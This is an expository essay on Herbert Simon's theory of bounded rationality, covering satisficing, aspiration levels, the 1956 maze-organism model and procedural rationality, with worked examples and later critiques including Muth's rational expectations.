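# Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality: satisficing, aspiration levels and procedural rationality

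## Economic man and Simon's doubts about him, 1934 to 1955

Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist who studied how people make decisions. He trained as a political scientist at the University of Chicago, later worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and won the 1978 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics. He is best known for bounded rationality, the idea that people pursue their goals sensibly but have too little knowledge and computing power to choose in the way economic theory describes. He proposed that people satisfice instead of searching for the best option, which means they look through options and take one that is good enough. The term "bounded rationality" dates from 1957, but the doubts behind it go back to a field study Simon made as a student in 1934–35.

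Simon's target was the figure economists call economic man. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he described this man as having "impressively clear and voluminous" if incomplete knowledge of his surroundings, a stable and well-organized set of preferences, and enough skill at calculation to work out which course of action will take him highest on his own preference scale. This model is convenient for theorists, though its predictions may be wrong. As Simon (1978) remarked in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, his Nobel lecture, an economist who assumes perfect rationality can predict behavior from a description of the circumstances alone, without observing anyone's choices.

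### The classical rules of choice

To say exactly what economic man does, Simon set up a small vocabulary in the 1955 paper:

- $A$ is the set of alternatives open to the chooser, and $a$ is any one of them.
- $A_c$ is the part of $A$ that the chooser actually considers. It may be much smaller than $A$.
- $S$ is the set of possible outcomes, and $s$ is any one of them.
- $V(s)$ is the pay-off, the value the chooser places on outcome $s$.
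- $S_a$ is the set of outcomes that may follow if the chooser takes $a$. With complete information it has a single member.
- $P_a(s)$ is the probability that $s$ will follow from $a$. For each alternative these probabilities add up to 1.

Simon treated $V(s)$ as a number to keep things simple, though he noted that for many purposes a ranking of outcomes would do.

A street vendor must decide tonight what to load on the cart for tomorrow. The cart holds one kind of goods, and the takings depend on the weather. The numbers under "Sun" and "Rain" are pay-offs.

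| Alternative | Sun (probability 0.7) | Rain (probability 0.3) | Worst pay-off | Expected pay-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 100 | −20 | −20 | 64 |
| Sandwiches | 50 | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Umbrellas | 10 | 90 | 10 | 34 |

Simon gave three "classical" rules for a choice like this. Under the max-min rule, the vendor supposes that whatever goes on the cart, the worst will happen, and picks the alternative whose worst pay-off is highest:

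$$\max_{a \in A} \; \min_{s \in S_a} V(s)$$

The worst pay-offs are −20, 40 and 10, so the vendor loads sandwiches. The probabilities play no part.

Under the probabilistic rule, the vendor multiplies each pay-off by its probability, adds up the results for each alternative and takes the highest total:

$$\max_{a \in A} \; \sum_{s \in S_a} V(s)\,P_a(s)$$

For ice cream that is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−20) = 64, which beats 47 and 34. The vendor loads ice cream.

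The certainty rule applies when the vendor knows which outcome each alternative will bring. Writing $s_a$ for that one outcome, the vendor picks

$$\max_{a \in A} \; V(s_a)$$

If rain is certain, the pay-offs are −20, 40 and 90, and the vendor loads umbrellas.

The same table gives three different "rational" choices, depending on what the vendor knows or assumes about the weather. The choice also depends on which options the vendor considers. A vendor who has never thought of selling umbrellas has an $A_c$ containing only ice cream and sandwiches. Even with a perfect forecast of rain, that vendor will load sandwiches, earn 40, and never learn about the missing 50.

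The arithmetic is quick, but filling in the table is hard, and Simon's complaint begins there. The vendor has to know what the alternatives are and what each could lead to, in enough detail that nothing unforeseen can happen. Simon wrote that the scheme has no room for "unanticipated consequences." Every outcome also needs a pay-off, and the pay-offs need a complete ordering, so that for any two outcomes the vendor can say that one is better or that they are equally good. The probabilistic rule also requires a probability for every outcome, and the certainty rule requires the vendor to know for certain which outcome each alternative will produce.

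A defender of economic man can reduce the demands on the chooser somewhat by changing the decision rule. The max-min rule needs no probabilities, only a ranking of outcomes. But none of the rules works for a chooser who cannot identify the outcomes or compare them.

Simon then offered what he called his first empirical proposition, that there is "a complete lack of evidence" that people facing a choice of any complexity perform these computations, or could. He conceded that introspection does not settle the matter, since the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind. His proposition about missing evidence is weaker than a claim that people never choose this way, but it was enough to justify looking for some other process, as he wanted to do.

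### Playgrounds in Milwaukee

Simon had seen a case in which the table could not be filled in long before he had a notation for it. He enrolled at Chicago in 1933 and, according to INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, had decided by the age of nineteen to work on the science of making decisions. In 1934–35 he did a field study of public recreation in Milwaukee, his home city, where the school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds together. In Simon's telling, the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about the program's purpose, and neither seemed to be trying to expand at the other's expense. Yet they quarreled continually over how to divide money between physical upkeep and the staff who supervised play.

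The answer in Simon's economics textbooks was to balance the two kinds of spending at the margin, which means comparing the last bit of money spent on each. Suppose that moving a hundred dollars from mowing to play leaders loses 12 units of benefit from shabbier grounds and gains 30 from better supervision, for a net gain of 18. The next hundred dollars will gain less, because the most useful hours of supervision are already in place, and lose more, because the grounds are already suffering. The agencies should keep moving money until the last hundred dollars does equal good on either side. At that point no transfer can raise the total benefit, so the agencies have no reason to keep quarreling.

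Simon concluded that the two managers did not do this because "intellectually, they couldn't." The calculation needs a production function, which gives the amount of result for each amount of spending. Nobody had one for playgrounds or a way to measure one. The managers had rough but incompatible ideas of what spending achieved. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a green oasis in a gray city, while the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children played together with adult help. In the terms of Simon's 1955 paper, both men could see the alternatives well enough, since these were the ways of dividing a budget. But they could not say what outcomes each division would produce, and they had no common $V(s)$ for scoring them.

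Simon later treated the case as an example of what organization theorists call subgoal identification. When people cannot connect their actions to an organization's real goal, they judge them by a lesser goal that they can connect them to, such as tidy grounds or well-staffed play sessions. Which lesser goal they adopt depends on what they know and where they work.

This evidence is thin because it is a single case and the account comes from a lecture that Simon gave more than forty years later. The obvious rival explanation is an ordinary turf war, and the only evidence against it is his impression that the two men were not fighting one. He did not claim that the two explanations exclude each other, and he granted that self-interest and the drive for power can shape which subgoal a person settles on.

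A better test came by luck, when data became available on how businessmen had read a company's situation in a business policy casebook. DeWitt Dearborn and Simon published an analysis in 1958. The executives had all read the same case, but by Simon's summary, their own business experience mostly determined what they took the company's main problems to be. Sales executives saw a sales problem, and manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization. Accounting executives also saw a sales problem, so not everyone found trouble in their own department. The result suggests that a career teaches a person which facts to pick out.

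Later researchers had mixed success in finding the same effect. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, studied top executives in the field and found that the business function they had worked in had no effect on which changes they noticed in their organizations' surroundings. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, repeated the Dearborn and Simon study and a later one that had reached a different conclusion, and traced the disagreement to experimental procedure. Managers perceive more broadly when encouraged to name more problems. The departmental slant therefore looks more like a habit about where to look first, which a different question can partly undo, than a fixed blindness. It still counts against the model of economic man, who would see the same problem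 however the question was worded.

### *Administrative Behavior*

Simon developed the Milwaukee puzzle into a doctoral thesis in political science, which became the book *Administrative Behavior* (1947; fourth edition 1997). In the preface he complained that students of administration lacked even the words to describe a simple organization accurately. He offered a vocabulary and made little claim to a theory, beyond the conviction that "decision-making is the heart of administration." Earlier writers had concentrated on getting things done, but Simon asked how the people who do them choose one action over another. He wrote that the machine gunner fights the battle, and the major affects the result only by influencing the gunner's decisions.

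The book also lists the ways actual choice falls short of the ideal. People know only fragments of what will follow from their actions. They can only imperfectly imagine how they will value a future result. Very few of the possible alternatives occur to them. Simon argued that these limits are why a theory of administration is needed. If administrators knew everything, the theory would have nothing to explain except their goals. Since they do not, an organization can help by arranging what its members know, what they attend to and whose word they accept.

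Much of this came from Chester Barnard, the president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, who drew on his experience in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). Barnard argued that authority rests on the subordinate's willingness to accept orders, and that an organization survives as long as the inducements it gives its members are enough to secure their contributions. He also described executive decisions as "opportunistic," which Simon considered realistic. Simon thanked Barnard in his acknowledgments for the book, for an extremely careful review of the preliminary version of his own, and for a foreword.

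Simon's debt to John R. Commons is harder to specify. Commons was a leading American institutionalist, one of a loose group of economists who wanted their theory to take account of the laws and social arrangements within which people trade. He borrowed his language from the law and took the transaction as his basic unit of behavior. Simon read him from a young age, according to ETHW's *Herbert A. Simon*, a biographical entry on an engineering history site. Simon called Commons's writings difficult and credited them with "many insights" for his first studies of organizations, but in the lecture he did not say what the insights were. Commons had also influenced Barnard, so some of his influence on Simon may have come through Barnard.

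Looking back in 1978, Simon found a central gap in his own book. Limited rationality there was "largely characterized as a residual category", meaning whatever remained once a person fell short of knowing everything. That description can explain why the vendor might fail to load umbrellas on a wet day, but it doesn't help predict what the vendor will load. For that, Simon needed a positive account of how someone with a half-empty table decides.

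Scholars disagree about whether Simon already had a theory of satisficing in 1947. Brown (2004) argues in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)* that Simon first put forward satisficing in *Administrative Behavior* and only adjusted the definition afterwards. Simon encouraged this reading. In the introduction to the 1957 edition, he explained the book in terms of people who satisfice, although the word does not appear in the original text. In 1997 he wrote that there was "essentially nothing in it that I wish to retract."

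Barros, in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality* (2010), calls this an anachronism. He reads the limits in the 1947 book as limits on what people know, which still allow them to act with full rationality on the knowledge they have. Simon was applying economic theory to a new field, not yet trying to revise it. He devoted a chapter to the "criterion of efficiency," under which an administrator chooses the alternative that yields the largest result from given resources. Barros also cites Antonio Maria da Silveira, a former student who raised the point with Simon in 1991. According to Silveira, Simon agreed that maximization was the theme of the early book and directed him to the 1955 paper for satisficing. *Empiricism in Herbert Simon* (2017) supports Barros with passages from the early book, including one stating that "this maximization is the aim of administrative activity" and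 another defining subjective rationality as getting the most that the person's actual knowledge allows.

Barros's reading is the stronger one. Like the vendor who never thought of umbrellas, the 1947 administrator considers too small a set of options, $A_c$, and forecasts poorly, but still tries to choose the best option in that set. A satisficer, by contrast, stops looking once an option is good enough, even when a better one may be within reach. Simon's wording in 1955 also supports Barros. He wrote that both economic man and "his brother 'administrative man'" needed "fairly drastic revision."

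## Choosing what is good enough: the papers of 1955 and 1956

In his 1955 paper, Simon changed the classical model of choice in two ways. He made the pay-offs much cruder and replaced the comparison of all options with a search that can stop early. He had worked out the ideas with four colleagues in the summer of 1952 and drafted the paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He admitted that psychologists had not yet supplied the facts a definitive theory would need, so he drew his hypotheses from common experience.

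### Satisfactory or unsatisfactory

Simon's example is a person selling a house who considers 15,000 dollars an acceptable price, anything higher satisfactory and anything lower unsatisfactory. The pay-off $V(s)$ then needs only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. Simon wrote that psychologists would put the boundary between the two at the seller's aspiration level, while economists would put it at the price where the seller does not care whether the house sells.

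An obvious objection is that any sensible seller prefers 25,000 dollars to 16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next, so the higher offer may not exist when the lower one needs an answer. He also replied that extra money may matter less and less above a certain price, in which case two values can approximate the seller's finer preferences. The second reply does not help much here, since few sellers would be indifferent to an extra 9,000 dollars on a 16,000-dollar house. The first is stronger, but it only covers choices in which the options come in sequence.

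With two-valued pay-offs, the chooser can follow a simple rule:

1. Find a set of outcomes $S'$ that are all satisfactory, so that $V(s) = 1$ for every $s$ in $S'$.
2. Find an alternative $a$ whose possible outcomes all lie in $S'$, so that $S_a \subseteq S'$.

Suppose the street vendor's aspiration level is 30. Ice cream fails because it brings −20 in rain, and umbrellas fail because they bring only 10 in sun. Sandwiches pass in both kinds of weather. The vendor does not need to know probabilities or exact pay-offs, only whether each pay-off reaches 30.

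The rule is strict because a single bad possibility disqualifies an option, however unlikely it is. In the 1953 draft, Simon listed two looser versions. The chooser could accept an option if its expected pay-off reached the required level, or if its probability of falling short was small enough. If the vendor requires an expected pay-off of 45, both ice cream (64) and sandwiches (47) pass. Unlike the strict rule, these versions use probabilities, and Simon left both versions out of the published paper.

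The rule also reduces the information the chooser has to gather. At first the chooser may have only a rough idea of where each alternative leads. An optimizer would have to refine that idea for every alternative, but a satisficer can pick out some satisfactory outcomes and investigate only the alternatives that seem to lead there. Once the chooser confirms that an alternative leads to a satisfactory outcome, more information cannot improve the choice, because no outcome scores higher than 1. The chooser therefore never has to estimate what further information would cost.

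Simon thought chess players do something like this in the middle and end game. White picks a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, then works through Black's replies. If Black can escape, White tries another move. Simon estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ legal sequences, at roughly 32 legal moves per turn. When he searched two middle-game positions for a good move instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each.

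That is an enormous reduction, but two positions are a small sample and Simon was his own test subject. As he noted, the saving also depends on the game, since the player must recognize a good share of the winning positions as won. If most of them looked unclear until the last move, the player would have to search much further.

### Several goals and no common scale

Classical theory requires a single ranking of outcomes, so a person who cares about several things needs some way to trade them against each other. Simon gave the example of comparing jobs on salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. In place of one pay-off he used a list of them, $V_1, V_2, \dots, V_n$, each with its own aspiration level $k_i$. An outcome is satisfactory if

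$$V_i(s) \ge k_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Suppose one job pays 90,000 dollars in a city with 90 sunny days a year, and another pays 65,000 in a city with 200. The first offers 25,000 dollars more and 110 fewer sunny days. To choose between them, an optimizer has to decide whether a sunny day is worth more or less than about 227 dollars. A satisficer who wants at least 60,000 dollars and 150 sunny days takes the second job without having to decide how much a sunny day is worth.

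The drawback is that a surplus on one goal cannot make up for a shortfall on another. The same person would turn down a job paying 200,000 dollars in a city with 149 sunny days. Most people would surely relax the sunshine requirement in that case. This suggests that separate levels work best as a first screen, with some trade-offs between goals when an option narrowly fails.

Simon used the same device for two other problems. When a group decides, each $V_i$ can be one member's pay-off, and a satisfactory outcome is one that every member can accept. When the outcome is uncertain, each $V_i$ can be the pay-off in one possible state of the world. If all the levels are equal, that level is a guaranteed minimum, like the vendor's 30.

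He also pointed to a parallel in linear programming, a mathematical method for planning under constraints. Practitioners distinguish between finding a feasible plan, which breaks none of the constraints, and finding the optimal one. Simon mentioned a wartime mobilization plan that has to stay within the available work force and steel-making capacity. Suppose a country makes $x$ tanks and $y$ trucks under these limits:

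$$3x + y \le 120 \ \text{(steel)}, \qquad x + y \le 60 \ \text{(labor)}.$$

If the value of a plan is $5x + 3y$, the best plan is 30 tanks and 30 trucks, worth 240. A satisficing planner drops the search for the maximum and adds one more inequality, such as

$$5x + 3y \ge 200.$$

A plan for 25 tanks and 30 trucks meets all three conditions and is worth 215, so the planner can stop there. The pay-off has become another requirement, like the steel. But the method depends on the minimum pay-off, which Simon said has to be set "reasonably." If the planner demands 250, no plan qualifies, while a minimum of 50 would allow some very wasteful ones.

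### When nothing qualifies, or too much does

Optimizing over a finite list of options always gives an answer, though there may be ties, whereas Simon's rule may accept no option or more than one. If the vendor's aspiration level is 45, none of the three goods passes, and if it is 5, both sandwiches and umbrellas do.

When several options would be satisfactory, Simon's solution is to examine options in sequence and take the first satisfactory one. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate plays it without looking for another. This rule helps an observer predict the choice only as far as the order of search is known. Offers for a house arrive in an order anyone can see, but for the chess player, Simon conceded, "we have no theory that predicts the order" in which moves are examined.

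Simon let the aspiration level change to deal with cases where no option is satisfactory. Under what he called a "vague principle," the level rises when a person finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. A falling level eventually makes some option satisfactory. A rising level rules out surplus options, so the number that remain acceptable tends toward one.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon traced the principle to theories of aspiration by Kurt Lewin, a German-American psychologist, and others. Lewin's circle had studied people who repeated a task and set themselves a goal for each attempt. The goals usually went up after a success and down after a failure. Simon used this observation to explain when a search ends.

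Some later evidence fits the idea that satisfaction ends a search. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains*, analyzed data from 198 people who chose repeatedly between a safe and a risky option and saw the result each time. Of these, 63 percent switched between the options more often when the results were losses than when they were gains, and 35 percent did the reverse. A person who counts any gain as acceptable would behave like the majority. The difference in switching between losses and gains also shrank as the choices went on. People may have been lowering their aspirations, but this is a guess, because the data record only choices.

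A frustrated chooser can also look for more options. In Simon's notation, the considered set $A_c$ grows when satisfactory alternatives are scarce and shrinks when they are plentiful. He described choosers as more persistent when they rely more on widening this set than on lowering their aspiration level. He found some informal evidence of widening when he gave students and friends a problem about running a hot-dog stand, in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, and nobody could calculate the odds. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the given options and tried to invent safer ones.

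Simon did not specify the size of any of these adjustments, which limits what the theory can predict. Suppose a house seller starts with an aspiration level of 18,000 dollars and receives weekly offers of 16,000, 15,800 and 17,500. If the level drops by 500 dollars after each refusal, the house sells in the third week for 17,500. If it drops by 2,500, the house sells in the second week for 15,800. The seller is satisficing in both cases, and Simon's theory fits both sales equally well until someone measures how fast the aspiration level falls.

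The theory also does not specify when the seller should stop lowering the price and look for more buyers. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) turns the 1955 account into an algorithm and treats both kinds of adjustment as parts of satisficing. Simon did not specify the speeds of adjustment or the order of search, so a programmer has to supply them to run such an algorithm.

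Simon agreed that a chooser could work out how long it is best to keep searching if pay-offs and search costs were both measurable in money. In an appendix, he calculated the best acceptance price for a house seller who knows the odds of future offers. But he argued that people generally do not know these costs or odds. How they should behave given what they know is a different question from how they would behave if they knew more.

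### The organism in the maze

The 1955 paper is about the chooser, and in it Simon promised a sequel about the chooser's surroundings. In that sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), he asked how simple a chooser could be and still survive. He imagined an organism that needs only food and lives in a maze of branching paths, with food at a few scattered points. It can see a short way ahead and store enough energy for a limited number of moves. It wanders until it sees food, goes to it and eats, and rests when it has time to spare.

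Simon was pleased enough with the model to turn it into a short story, "The Apple." *Models of my life 3*, an online copy of part of his autobiography, reprints the story. The hero, Hugo, lives alone in a castle of long, windowless rooms. Each room has four or five exits with glass doors that lock behind him, so he can never go back. He can see five or six rooms ahead, and a few rooms contain a table with a meal. When he is hungry, he looks through each door. If he sees no table, he picks a door, walks for ten minutes to the far end of the next room and looks again.

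The risk of starving depends on four quantities:

- $p$ is the share of points that hold food.
- $d$ is the number of paths leading on from each point.
- $v$ is the number of moves ahead that the organism can see.
- $H$ is the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves.

One move ahead there are $d$ points, two moves ahead there are $d^2$, and at the limit of sight there are $d^v$. Each time the organism moves, it therefore gains sight of $d^v$ new points. It can't spend all $H$ moves searching, because food at the limit of its sight takes $v$ moves to reach. That leaves $H - v$ moves, during which it sees $(H - v)d^v$ new points. Each of them is empty with probability $1 - p$. The organism starves if they are all empty, and if food lies at random the chance of that is

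$$Q = (1 - p)^{(H - v)\,d^{v}}.$$

The formula ignores any food already in view at the start, which makes little difference when food is rare.

In the story, Hugo could have estimated the share of rooms with food if he had known more mathematics. Each room has four doors and he can see five rooms ahead, so each move shows him $4^5 = 1{,}024$ new rooms. He usually spots food within an hour or two, or 6 to 12 rooms, so about one room in 10,000 has food. The table shows his risk for different ranges of sight, assuming he can walk through 105 rooms between meals.

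| Rooms ahead Hugo can see ($v$) | New rooms seen per move | Chance of starving before the next meal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 4 | 96% |
| 2 | 16 | 85% |
| 3 | 64 | 52% |
| 4 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 1 in 400 quadrillion |

Hugo is almost certain to starve if he cannot see ahead, and fairly safe if he can see five rooms. With five, his risk is 1 in 28,000 per meal, so at two meals a day he would starve about once in 38 years. Seeing a sixth room makes that risk negligible. Storing more food helps much less. If Hugo still sees five rooms but can walk through 125 rooms between meals instead of 105, the risk falls only to about 1 in 220,000. Each extra move he can make between meals adds a fixed amount to the exponent in the formula for his risk, while each extra room he can see multiplies it by nearly four.

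In these cases, Hugo never compares one meal with another or plans beyond the table he can see. He gets by with a little foresight instead of the calculation that classical theory assumes.

### Several needs, and a kind environment

Simon extended the model to an organism with several needs, and argued that it could still do without a utility function, a single scale for weighing one need against another. Suppose Hugo also has to find water, which is in other rooms. He has a separate reserve for each need and can look for whichever is running low. He never has to decide how much bread a glass of water is worth, because he is not giving up one to get the other.

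This works only as long as Hugo has enough time. His diary shows about three hours a day spent searching for food, two hours eating and ten hours idle. Two more needs that took five hours each would fill the idle time. If he had a further need, he would have to neglect something, and so decide what matters most. He could put this off somewhat by looking for several things on the same walk.

The result depends on other features of the environment too. The formula assumes that food is scattered at random. If the same number of tables stood in groups of a hundred that came into view together, Hugo would get far fewer separate chances to find a meal, and with a view of five rooms his risk of starving would rise from 1 in 28,000 to about 90 percent. He would then do better to learn what the approach to a group of tables looks like. The model also has no rivals who might eat the food first, and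 a second dinner is of no use to Hugo. If he could store or sell spare meals, he would have a reason to look for the best table.

The result therefore concerns the match between a chooser and its surroundings, as Simon's title suggests. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, stresses this aspect of Simon's thinking and notes that Simon saw his organism as similar to the robots of Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist who built simple machines that found their way around a room. It is less clear how far the result applies to people, because a person in a modern economy has many more wants than Hugo and can usually exchange one good for another.

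Simon saw part of this difficulty himself, since Hugo does not stay content. One day Hugo passes up a meal of dark rye bread because he has imagined the smell of white French bread, and later he wants ripe olives too. He searches longer, though at first this only uses up idle time. His aspirations have risen, as Simon predicted in the 1955 paper for someone who finds satisfactory options easily, which makes a safe environment more demanding.

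### The words "satisfice" and "bounded rationality"

Simon described these ideas before he named them. In the 1955 paper, he wrote of "limited" and "approximate" rationality and of choices that people find "good enough," but he used neither "satisfice" nor "bounded rationality." He introduced "satisfice" in the 1956 paper to contrast with "optimize." People often explain the word as a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice," though it already existed in northern English dialect as a form of "satisfy."

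Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in *Models of Man* (1957), a collection of his mathematical essays. The papers of 1955 and 1956 are chapters 14 and 15, according to the bibliography in *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001*. In the book, Simon stated the principle that the human mind can frame and solve only very small problems compared with those a person would have to solve to behave in an objectively rational way, or even to come reasonably close.

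The principle of bounded rationality concerns the mind's capacity relative to the size of a problem, so people can be perfectly rational when the problem is small. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe without a mistake, for example. In larger problems, people have to work with a simplified picture of their situation. Simon had already argued in 1955 that the differences between that picture and reality explain much of what happens inside organizations.

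## From outcomes to procedures: the 1976 paper and the 1978 Nobel lecture

Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) distinguishes two meanings of "rational," one used by economists and the other by psychologists. Behavior is substantively rational when it is appropriate to a person's goals, given the conditions and constraints the person faces. It is procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation." An observer who knows the person's goal and circumstances can judge whether an action is substantively rational, but judging whether it is procedurally rational requires knowing how the person reached the decision.

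A person can be substantively rational without being procedurally rational, or the reverse. A student who picks the right answer by rolling a die is substantively rational but hasn't deliberated. A doctor who reasons well from a faulty test result is procedurally rational but prescribes the wrong drug. Simon thought economists had been able to ignore psychology because they studied only substantive rationality, which they could work out from a person's goals and circumstances.

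### The cheapest diet and the shortest route

Simon's example of substantive rationality is the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements. Suppose a shopper can buy only beans and rice and needs at least 80 grams of protein and 2,000 calories a day. A serving of beans costs 40 cents and has 20 grams of protein, and a serving of rice costs 20 cents and has 5 grams. Each has 200 calories. The cheapest adequate diet is two servings of beans and eight of rice, for 2.40 dollars. Rice alone would cost 3.20 dollars and beans alone 4 dollars. At these prices, the mixed diet is the only substantively rational choice, whether the shopper calculated it or guessed.

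The diet problem is easy to solve by linear programming. Simon contrasted it with the travelling-salesman problem, in which a salesman must visit every city on a list and return home by the shortest route. With $n$ cities there are $(n-1)!/2$ possible round trips. Ten cities allow 181,440, but 25 allow about $3 \times 10^{23}$, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about ten million years. A shortest route exists, but the salesman can't use it if nobody can find it. He needs a good method of search, such as going to the nearest unvisited city each time and then straightening out any crossings in the route. For problems like this, Simon argued, a theory of rationality becomes a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions.

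Simon was too pessimistic about the traveling salesman problem. He wrote that its possibilities outrun the capacities of computers "present and prospective." Yet mathematicians had already found a provably shortest tour of 49 American cities in 1954, and by 2006 a team had done the same for 85,900 points. They did it by ruling out enormous groups of routes at once. Computer chess has advanced even further. In 1976 Simon wrote that every Class A player, a strong amateur, was far better than any program. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and today's programs can beat any human player.

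These advances contradict his forecasts but do little to weaken his argument. The route-finders succeeded by inventing better procedures, which he thought a theory of rationality should study. Chess programs play perfectly only in endgames with few pieces, where they can look up the answer. Otherwise they examine some of the possible continuations and estimate who is ahead. Simon also expected people's decisions to change as their tools for calculation improved, and better tools would let them solve more problems exactly.

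Two years later, Simon put the point about difficulty more carefully in *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought* (1978). He drew on the theory of computational complexity, which concerns how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size. If the work grows as $n^3$, a problem with 50 variables takes 125,000 steps. If it grows as $2^n$, the same problem takes about $10^{15}$ steps, and each further variable doubles the total. Researchers suspected that the work grows exponentially for many standard scheduling problems. Simon concluded that bigger computers would not remove the need to approximate. But he noted that most of the theorems concern the hardest cases of each type of problem. A particular case can be much easier, as the 85,900-point tour shows.

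Simon found it harder to say what counts as "appropriate" deliberation. The salesman's case has a clear standard, since one can compare the lengths of the routes that different methods find in an hour. Simon met a case with no such standard when he chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on car emissions. In principle, the committee could have calculated the best level of control from the cost of cutting emissions, their effect on the air, the effect of the air on health, and a price for life and health. It knew only the cost of cutting emissions, and only roughly. As with the Milwaukee playgrounds, nobody had the numbers for the textbook method. Simon admitted that we know little about how reasonable people decide in such circumstances, and even less about whether their methods have any merit.

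### Guessing games and chess masters

Simon's evidence about how people actually choose began with laboratory tests of subjective expected utility, the theory that people choose the option with the highest expected utility, given their own beliefs about the odds. He read the experiments as showing that most people behave as the theory predicts when a gamble is simple and transparent, but that many of them depart from it when the gamble is even slightly more complicated.

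In one experiment, subjects see a random sequence of two symbols, 70 percent X and 30 percent O, and earn a reward for each symbol they predict correctly. Someone who always guesses X will be right 70 percent of the time. Subjects almost never do this. They look for patterns and end up guessing X about 70 percent of the time and O about 30 percent. Since their guesses have no connection with what comes next, their expected score is

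$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.$$

The subjects therefore lose 12 correct guesses in every hundred by looking for patterns. Simon knew of only one group of exceptions, expert game theorists who had taken the test at RAND. The result is a clear failure of substantive rationality. It is less clear whether the subjects also deliberated badly, because looking for a pattern is a sensible way to start if nobody has told you there isn't one.

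Simon drew evidence about experts from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had studied how experts choose their moves, and Simon and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon continued the work. They found that an expert seldom considers as many as 100 branches before moving. Experts need to consider so few because they remember many familiar patterns of pieces and ways to exploit them. This lets a master play many weaker opponents at once, spending only a few seconds on each move. Experts also form an aspiration for the position and stop searching when they find a move that meets it, like the satisficer in the 1955 paper.

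This is much better evidence than Simon's two middle-game positions of 1955, but chess has fixed rules and a definite end. Simon also cited two studies from the 1960s of choices outside the laboratory. Geoffrey Clarkson had written a computer simulation of how an investment trust officer chose stocks, and Peer Soelberg had followed graduating management students as they looked for jobs. Simon said both supported his account, but he could offer few newer examples. In his Nobel lecture two years later, he said the case studies of business decisions were almost uniformly consistent with his kind of model, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to use them to test it formally.

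### One planning rule and two conclusions

Simon also had practical experience of replacing an impossible calculation with a manageable one. In the 1950s he worked with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth on a rule for setting a factory's production and work force when orders fluctuate. The factory can hold stock or change its output, and both cost money. The stock left over from this month's decision affects next month's, so an exact solution has to account for every later month and every possible level of orders, which in general required far too much computation.

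The team made the problem tractable by assuming that costs are quadratic, which means that they rise with the square of a quantity such as a production error. A one-month version shows why this helps. If the factory makes $x$ units, orders turn out to be $D$, and the cost of a mismatch is $(x - D)^2$, then the expected cost is

$$E\big[(x - D)^2\big] = \big(x - E[D]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(D).$$

The manager cannot change the variance, so the best plan is to make $x$ equal to expected orders. If orders will be either 80 or 120, with equal chances, the manager should make 100. If they will be either 0 or 200, also with equal chances, the manager should still make 100, and needs to know only the average. Without quadratic costs, the average is no longer enough. If each missed order costs 3 dollars and each unsold unit costs 1 dollar, the best plan is 120 units in the first case and 200 in the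 second.

Simon thought that many real costs, though not quadratic, were close enough for the rule to give good decisions. He counted this approach as a form of satisficing because the team had found the optimum for a simplified world and expected only an acceptable result in the real one. A planner could instead keep a more realistic model and settle for a satisfactory answer within it. He considered neither approach better in general.

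Simon's colleague John Muth drew a very different conclusion from the same mathematics. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, Muth (1961) proposed that people's expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. He cited Simon among those who thought economists assumed too much rationality, and replied that models of change over time "do not assume enough."

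Muth's main example is a market in which producers must decide on output before they know the price. Suppose buyers take $200 - 2p$ thousand hogs at price $p$, and farmers raise $50 + p^e$ thousand, where $p^e$ is the price they expect. The market balances at a price of 50 dollars and 100,000 hogs. One year, disease kills 20,000 hogs and the price rises to 60. In the older "cobweb" theory, farmers expect last year's price to continue, so they raise 110,000 hogs the next year and the price falls to 45. They then cut back, and the price rises to 52.50. Each year they err in the opposite direction. With rational expectations, farmers know that the disease has passed and correctly expect a price of 50.

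Muth argued that if farmers kept making the cobweb mistake, anyone who understood the market could profit by speculating in hogs or selling forecasts, and the opportunity would disappear. He did not assume that farmers solve equations, all expect the same price or forecast perfectly. He also had some evidence, since farmers' average expectations had proved more accurate than simple extrapolation and real hog cycles were too long for the cobweb theory. The paper attracted little notice at first, according to the policy magazine Regulation (2006), but the economist Robert Lucas later popularized the idea.

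The most technical of Simon's objections to Muth's rational expectations hypothesis is that acting on an average forecast maximizes profit only when costs are quadratic, so he preferred the name "consistent expectations." The objection holds for the version Muth worked out in detail. But Muth also stated his hypothesis for the whole probability distribution of outcomes, and that form does not depend on quadratic costs.

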